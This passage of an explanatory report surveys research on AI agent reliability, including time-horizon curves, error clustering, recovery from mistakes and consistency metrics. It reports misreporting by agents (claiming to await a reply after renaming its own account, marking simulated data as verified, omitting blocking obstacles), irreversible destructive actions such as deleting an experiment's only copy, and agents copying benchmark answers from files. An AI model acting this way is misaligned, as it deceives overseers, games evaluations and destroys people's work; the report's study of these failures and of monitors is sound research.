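The rule also converts the horizon at one success rate into the horizon at another. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, close to the predicted third given the noise.

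Ord found that this model fit the data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found something similar on a public collection of mathematical programming problems, where the two curves ranked the AI models alike and gave similar horizons.

The model fit human results less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model would imply 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also noted that the gap could arise because the human data mixed people of different skill. Weaker testers fail early, so the results on long tasks come mostly from stronger ones.

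### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, so the horizons at higher rates matter more for most uses. METR's 2025 figures for GPT-5 were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. On the logistic curve, the odds of success rise by a fixed factor each time the task shrinks by a fixed factor. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and requires tasks 5.48 times shorter. Reaching 99%, or odds of 99:1, takes $\ln 99 / \ln 4 = 3.31$ such reductions from the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is therefore $5.48^{3.31}$, or about 281, times shorter than 137 minutes, which is 29 seconds. Ord's model, which assumes a constant hazard, gives a 99% horizon of two minutes.

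There is a third candidate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the hazard may change with time:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, rises over time if $k$ is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls if $k$ is below 1. A Weibull curve through GPT-5's two figures has a $k$ of about 0.67 and gives a 99% horizon of 14 seconds.

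The table repeats the calculation for longer 50% horizons, including a hypothetical one of 40 hours, a full work week. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original paper on time horizons, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and the logistic columns use that finding. The Weibull column uses $k = 0.6$, a typical value for language models in Hamilton's fits.

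| 50% horizon | 99%, constant hazard | 99%, logistic (80% horizon 4 times shorter) | 99%, logistic (80% horizon 6 times shorter) | 99%, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 214 minutes (GPT-5, revised) | 3.1 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 34 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 51 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 40 hours | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

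An agent with a 50% chance of completing a week-long task might be 99% reliable on half-hour tasks or only on two-minute tasks, depending on the curve used. The curves agree in the middle, where most of the data are, and diverge at the ends. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted better for seven models and the Weibull curve for seven others. He estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the two apart at failure rates around 0.01%.

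METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. The results would also depend heavily on the choice of curve and on faulty tasks. If 1% of the tasks are impossible or have a broken scoring program, even a flawless agent scores no more than 99%. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and updated 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could cheat.

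Even the 80% figure is uncertain, because it depends partly on how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) noted that the curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit its upper and lower ends separately, so an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon without getting worse at easy ones. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one curve-fitting mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It warned that results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as models solved more of the tasks.

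Moss (2026) points out in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. An agent may succeed 80% of the time on an hour-long task of typical difficulty but much less often on a randomly chosen one, because some of those will be unusually hard. Moss estimates that accounting for this changes 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. A manager using an 80% horizon to decide which jobs to hand over needs to know whether it refers to tasks of typical difficulty or to randomly chosen ones.

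### Whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on

In Hamilton's fits, $k$ was below 1 for every model, which would mean an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has survived. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton read this difference as a sign that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while models make random errors throughout. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their $k$ was no better.

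This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. When Weibull and logistic curves are each fitted to all the tasks, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

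A later paper, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), undercuts the claim that hazards decline. It proves that a curve of success against task length can't show how the hazard changes within a task, however precise the curve is. Ord had raised the same problem about people of different skill, and here it comes from tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 90% chance. The hazard calculated from the curve would fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, even though it stays constant within every task.

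| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 11% |

The apparent hazard falls from 50% to 11%, but the hazard within each task never changes. The agent fails nearly all the hard tasks early, so mostly easy tasks remain in the later rows. Zhao shows that a fit across many tasks can give a $k$ below 1 whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

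Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. In the example, two separate attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, the average of 81% and 1%. One attempt at a two-hour task succeeds equally often. These rates always match when the hazard within each task is constant, because two one-hour attempts carry the same total risk as one two-hour attempt. If two one-hour attempts both succeed more often than one two-hour attempt does, the hazard within tasks is rising.

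Agents' attempts at the same task do agree unusually often. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts at METR's fitted success rates. Zhao used this agreement to estimate $k$ for ten leading models in METR's newer data. Nine had rising hazards in the main analysis, but none of the ten results was clear when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, so the evidence for rising hazards is fragile.

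It also depends on the assumption that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B received 100 chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short versions, but in only 573 of 800 attempts at the long versions.

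The effect appeared in three more experiments on new chains. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps cut success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the loss for Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens, and for about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

These were small models on an artificial task, and nobody has shown that METR's long tasks are harder from the start. They may be, since large programming projects usually come with more files and longer instructions. If so, agents fail at long tasks partly because of this initial difficulty, and not only because there is more time in which to fail. The compounding law accounts only for the extra time.

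When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. A hospital could similarly reduce errors by splitting a day's rescheduling into smaller jobs, but somebody has to check the intermediate schedule before the next job begins. Otherwise, each new job may start from a wrong schedule, and the risks compound as before.

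### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Time horizons are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results.

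The time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for AI systems well overall, but the curve relating the two was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, mainly for models of the GPT-4 period.

The flat stretch also makes the 99% calculations less trustworthy. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and the logistic curve puts its 99% horizon at 29 seconds. That estimate depends on the assumption that success rises at a steady rate as tasks get shorter, even through the range where shorter tasks are hardly any easier.

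Horizons have still grown rapidly, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, the rescaled estimates matched METR's plot almost exactly. METR's plot is therefore a good guide to how fast models are improving at software tasks, even where its minutes are not comparable. Whether this holds for much longer tasks is unknown, since the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond the range METR has measured.

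### The newest measurements

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models' full ability. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, and couldn't find an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR judged the advance roughly in line with the existing trend.

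METR found that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research problem, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. These failures had little to do with how long it could keep working. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a confident answer would take more time and evidence.

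METR updated its measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. If horizons keep doubling every 89 days, as they had since 2024 in METR's January figures, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 18 months after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard. On the Weibull curve with a $k$ of 0.6, the lag would be about two and a half years. Both figures assume that all horizons grow at the same rate. METR expects this because the 50% and 80% trends have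 been similar, but nobody has measured the trend at 99%.

The November update also included tasks that a program can't score. In one task that Newsroom America describes, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer, and have no equally easy way to reward good judgement.

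A model's time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to how well it will do other jobs that take people equally long. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which the time people needed for a task only weakly predicted whether AI would succeed, both on questions about videos and across a wide range of economically useful tasks. A coordinator might take twenty minutes to reschedule an operating department, far less time than people need for the software tasks that the best agents now complete. But the coordinator must judge which patient can safely wait, and METR's horizons provide almost no evidence about how well AI makes such decisions.

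## How agents miss their mistakes and fail to recover

An agent that makes mistakes can still complete long tasks if it repairs most of them before they do harm. Final scores don't show whether agents repair their mistakes, because a run with no errors and a run with five repaired errors both count as one success. Researchers have to read trajectories step by step to tell the two runs apart.

### Marking the first mistake in 2,518 runs

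*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs from three fields. In 1,851 runs, the agent typed commands into a Linux terminal, which the study calls computer use. In 565, it tried to fix reported problems in real software projects, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. These runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

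A step counts as a mistake only if the agent commits to something rather than just reading, the choice is wrong given the information the agent had at the time, and it leads away from a solution. An agent that books a surgical scope because the database lists it as free makes no mistake, even if a technician has already taken the scope. The stockroom agent did make a mistake when it overlooked a cancellation email and recorded a delivery.

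Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement on the exact step had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the labels are good but not certain. For the software and terminal runs, the team also took labels for every step from existing datasets and checked them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted 6,967 mistakes into types and judged whether each was a root fault or a consequence of an earlier mistake. If an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed and then issues five commands that fail, it has made one root fault with five consequences. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. A developer who chose what to fix by counting error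 messages would therefore focus on commands, although the trouble more often starts with a false belief or a bad plan. A second model agreed with Gemini fairly well on the broad groups but poorly on the 78 narrow types, so the counts for individual types are unreliable.

### What happens after the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it still solves the task after a mistake. After a first mistake, agents failed to recover in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged the mistake in their written reasoning, and in 72.6% they kept acting without correcting it or declared the job done. All three failures occurred together in only 13.7% of runs. When agents did notice a mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

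The results behind these averages differ widely between fields. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, yet they went on to solve the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but went on to solve only 19% of the tasks. The published counts imply that software agents solved about three-quarters of the tasks on which they made no labelled mistake, so mistakes barely lowered their success rate. Computer-use agents solved about half of such tasks, so mistakes lowered their success rate much more.

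Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback from tests. Suppose a software agent breaks one function while fixing another. When it runs the project's tests, a failure identifies the broken function, so the agent can repair it and run the tests again. It doesn't have to realise that its earlier reasoning was wrong. An agent that sets up a server through a terminal may also see an error message, but it often has no test to check whether its repair does what the user wanted.

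This is plausible, and the pattern appeared under all four harnesses in the study. But terminal tasks and software repairs differ in more than their feedback, and nobody ran the same tasks with and without tests. Rahman and colleagues call the differences between fields and the results on recovery and detection directional. Some of their counts are also inconsistent. For example, the benchmark they drew from the corpus contains 600 software runs, but the corpus has only 565.

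Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Within each field, the success rates of agents that noticed and agents that didn't were within about two percentage points. A hospital therefore gains little from an agent that writes "I may have double-booked this room" if the agent can't find out which booking to move.

In software and computer use, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that the annotators had labelled correct. This is partly a result of the definitions, because in about 43% of all failed runs the annotators found no single turning point and labelled every step correct. Among failed runs with a labelled mistake, roughly seven in ten still ended on a step labelled correct, so the end of a run is a poor guide to whether it worked.

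Rahman and colleagues describe the 43% as failures that build up gradually over several weak decisions, though some may instead contain mistakes that the annotators missed. Either way, an overseer who waits for one clearly wrong step would not stop any of them.

### Why wrong steps come in clusters

In the software runs, agents made mistakes on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A two-state chain is a simple model of this, in which the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was right or wrong.

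Let $a$ be the chance of a mistake after a correct step, $b$ the chance after a wrong step, and $w$ the long-run share of wrong steps. A wrong step follows either a correct one or another wrong one, so

$$w = a(1-w) + bw \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{a}{1+a-b}$$

This gives $0.030/0.626$, or 4.8%, for software and $0.053/0.472$, or 11.2%, for computer use. The table compares the chain's errors to independent errors with the same long-run rate.

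| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong steps, from the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of steps labelled wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average streak of wrong steps, independent errors | 1.05 steps | 1.13 steps |
| Average streak of wrong steps, chain | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Chance of 30 steps with no mistake, independent errors | 23% | 3% |
| Chance of 30 steps with no mistake, chain | 40% | 20% |
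| Runs with no labelled mistake | 54% | 55% |

With errors this clustered, about one in five computer-use runs of 30 steps would be flawless, where the compounding law predicts almost none.

Mistakes are even more clustered in the real runs. More than half of the computer-use runs contain no labelled mistake, while the rest contain 7.5 each on average. Run length explains some of this, since short runs leave less room for mistakes. The other likely reason is that some tasks are much harder for the agent than others.

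Rahman and colleagues write that one wrong step makes the next about 11 times more likely to be wrong in computer use, a jump from 5.3% to 58.1%, and about 14 times more likely in software. But a wrong step may just be a sign of a hard task, where the next step was more likely to be wrong anyway. Zhao raised the same problem about hazard rates. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence that mistakes cause more mistakes, because they planted the errors.

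The chain also makes recovery look easier than it is. It returns to the "correct" state after about two steps, but a correct step doesn't necessarily repair the damage from an earlier mistake, as the stockroom example showed.

### Contrary evidence that agents don't use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the observations it received contained evidence of the error. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done and the account still renamed.

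To find out how common this is, the researchers had Claude annotate 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs for which people had already marked a decisive mistake, Claude traced the error to a step before the marked one, usually a plan or list of facts that contained the wrong assumption.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

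These numbers don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. It leaves out every run that succeeded because the agent responded to contrary evidence, and the software results suggest there are many of those. Also, no human checked Claude's annotations beyond comparing them with the marked steps.

Agents retried, replanned or reacted in some other way in 34 runs, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, a new plan changed the agent's next action but kept the underlying belief.

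The same difficulty appears in a simpler test where every action is reversible. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get from one Wikipedia page to another within 30 clicks by choosing links. Every page in the game has a route to every other, so a wrong click delays the model but never cuts off the target. Gemini 3.1 won 96% of the easy games, whose shortest routes take three or four clicks, but only 29% of the hard ones, whose shortest routes take seven or eight.

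The slightly older Gemini 3 revisited at least one page in 86% of the hard games and won a tenth of those. It won every hard game in which it didn't revisit a page. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because a losing game lasts for all 30 clicks, which leaves more time to revisit pages, and going back can be a sensible way out of a dead end. The models' own writing is stronger evidence. In the games that Ziomek and colleagues read closely, the models nearly always acknowledged returning to a page, but many kept alternating between neighbouring pages until they ran out of clicks.

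A person can help a stuck agent if it reports what is blocking it. Newer models don't necessarily do this better. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, in two of the company's tests, though they scored about the same on most of its other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so developers can reduce the problem without retraining the model.

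### Actions that an agent can't take back

Rahman and colleagues also searched all their runs for unsafe actions and found 65. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

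Only between 3 and 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model did the judging. But 54% of the unsafe actions came in steps labelled correct. The labels record whether a step leads away from a solution to the task, so a step that deletes someone else's experiment can be labelled correct. A monitor that checks only for progress would miss more than half of the unsafe actions, and a search for dangerous keywords would miss 77%.

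An agent can also do harm by repeating an action that has already worked. Suppose it tells a payment service to charge a customer, the service does so, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only an error, and if it sends the request again, the customer pays twice.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) created this situation in 12 business workflows. They ran each workflow with and without the fault, and measured recovery only where the agent had succeeded without the fault. Under a simple rule that resends any failed request up to three times, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of normal runs but recovered in only 21% of the matching faulty ones. It produced duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 66% of the faulty runs.

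The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to each request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Keys raised recovery to only 33% for Gemini and another recent model, GLM-5.2, because just three of the 12 services supported them. When the researchers added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. The failures therefore came mostly from the services and the retry rule, and a more intelligent model would not necessarily have avoided them.

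Keys don't help if a fault interrupts a job halfway. Sah and colleagues varied when the fault occurred in four multi-part workflows and compared the simple rule with one that first checks whether the change has already happened.

| When the fault occurred | Recovery, resend at once | Recovery, check and then resend |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

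Checking the state let the agent finish only one of the four half-finished jobs, a cloud deployment in which it could see what was already running and had a permitted way to complete the work. In another job, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. An agent needs to be able to repair the state as well as see it, and developers have to provide the means for both in advance.

The researchers introduced all these faults from outside the agent. An agent's own mistake is probably harder to repair, because it often produces no error message.

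### Finding the mistake from outside

Other models also struggle to locate agents' mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave six models the runs that contained a mistake and asked for the first wrong step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 did best in computer use, at 32.3%. The models often came close, with GPT-5.5 within three steps of the right answer in about half of the runs in both fields.

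Models score much higher when they only have to judge whether a run contains a mistake, but their best scores are only slightly above what a program would get by flagging every run. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed runs a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The best F1 scores were 69.9% in software and 88.2% in computer use. Flagging every run would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%, because about half of the software runs and three-quarters of the computer-use runs in the test were flawed. In software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of flawed runs but also flagged more than half of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed 68% of the flawed runs.

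A small model with the right training can be more useful. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, which has only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. They first trained it to imitate correct analyses, then rewarded it for producing accurate ones itself. About nine steps in ten are correct, so Scout could judge most steps correctly by accepting all of them, but it would catch no errors. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout accepts by the share of wrong steps that it catches. Accepting every step in a flawed run therefore earns nothing for step judgements, whereas an average of the two shares would have given it 0.5.

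They then used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at a task. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten agents in which extra attempts didn't reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had worked. With Scout choosing among five attempts, success on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose instead, success reached 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Scout chose among about three attempts per task and raised success from 75.6% to 78.0%. It also gained three points in biology, a field it wasn't trained on.

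These gains show how well Scout judges whole runs, not how well it finds the first mistake. They also depend on being able to discard the attempts Scout rejects. A developer can do this with drafts of a program, but a hospital can't carry out five operating schedules and keep the best. It would have to test them in a simulation, which may contain the same errors about the wards as the agent's records.

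Wang and colleagues assessed which of a wider range of safeguards could have caught the error in each of their 95 runs. An independent judge could have done so in 74% of runs, and a written contract that fixes the task and its limits at the start could have in 67%. The figures were lower for rechecking beliefs against the environment (43%), a rule for stopping stalled runs (40%) and a requirement that every stored fact have a source (38%). Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

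These percentages come from reading the records; nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. The figure for independent judges is probably the most optimistic, because a judge can overlook evidence it has been given, as the six models did when they searched for the first mistake. A rule that rejects any delivery record without a scan from the stockroom door covers fewer kinds of error, but it doesn't depend on another model to detect them.

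## Whether agents repeat their successes and know when they will fail

When Scout chooses the best of five attempts, an agent's inconsistency is an advantage, because only one attempt has to succeed. A hospital that carries out one schedule a day needs the first attempt to work every day. If the agent can't do that, it needs to give low confidence to the schedules that turn out wrong, so that someone can check them before they are carried out.

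### Two agents that both average 80%

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task.

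| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The last row uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues, who take the share of successful runs on each task, $\hat{p}$, calculate $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because five runs sometimes agree by chance.

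As with the two scheduling agents that each got 90 of 100 cases right, the steady agent is easier to deploy safely if staff can recognise the tasks it fails and give them to a person. The erratic agent is the better choice only if failed attempts do no harm and something else can reliably pick out the successful ones.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They split their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

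| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
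| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the request has new wording, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination combined |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
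| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

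The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer and passes only if the booking database ends in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. The paper describes five runs of each task. Where possible, the team set the models to choose the most probable token every time, but outcomes still varied between runs. One cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

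The Princeton team's dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has corrected scores. The GAIA columns below come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test, and the τ-bench columns come from its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
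| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fault robustness | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but was hardly more consistent. With five runs per question, a consistency score of 0.60 means two attempts at the same question end differently about a quarter of the time.

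On τ-bench, the rise from 0.80 to 0.83 probably reflects a change on a single task. The published scores fit three runs per task better than the five stated in the paper. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.2 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for six of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so for five.

A high consistency score can also come from failing every time. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, scored 0.84 on GAIA, as high as the best models, although its accuracy was only 12.9%. An agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81, however erratic its few failures are. So the metric isn't fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intend it to be. This matters little for the comparison between the two GPT models, because agents with accuracies of 33% and 63% can both be very inconsistent.

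Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. Costs also varied enough to make budgeting difficult. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average.

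Rule-breaking has fallen much more clearly. On τ-bench, a language model checked each run for violations such as unauthorised changes, wrong refunds and skipped identity checks. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of cases, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.5. The violations GPT-5.5 still committed were slightly above medium severity on average, scoring 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Across the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

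The corrections to the dashboard show how easily such measurements go wrong. The original consistency formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, until four readers reported the mistake. The team also discovered that agents could appear both accurate and consistent by copying GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from public websites, and blocked access to both.

### Why rewording hurts more than broken tools

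The test of prompt robustness used GPT-4o to rewrite each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On GAIA, the median model kept 82% of its normal accuracy. Tool failures reduced accuracy much less, and 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of theirs.

A failed tool call usually produces an error message, and retrying is usually the right response, but misreading a request produces no error. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for different things, and its later steps build on what it finds. Rabanser and colleagues point out that τ-bench allows far fewer valid sequences of actions than GAIA, so a reworded request tends to lead to the same booking. Rewording lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 9% on GAIA but not at all on τ-bench.

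The fault test was also mild. The test software made 20% of calls fail, but it retried each failed call up to three times before the agent saw an error. The retries had success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or about 10%, of the faults reached the agent, which is roughly one call in 50. The faults in UndoBench, which could interrupt a change halfway, were much harder to recover from. High scores for fault robustness therefore show little more than that agents cope with occasional clean errors.

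Rewording can also change how hard a task is. One question in the paper asks about the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower, while a reworded version names Paris, which makes the question easier. Other rewordings may have made questions harder by making a detail less specific.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Within a family, the questions require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers asked each question six times, without tools. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

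$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A question with five right answers out of six scores $5/15$, or a third. The strictest measure multiplies the scores of all four questions in a family, so it requires 16 right answers.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | Four attempts at each question in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
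| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
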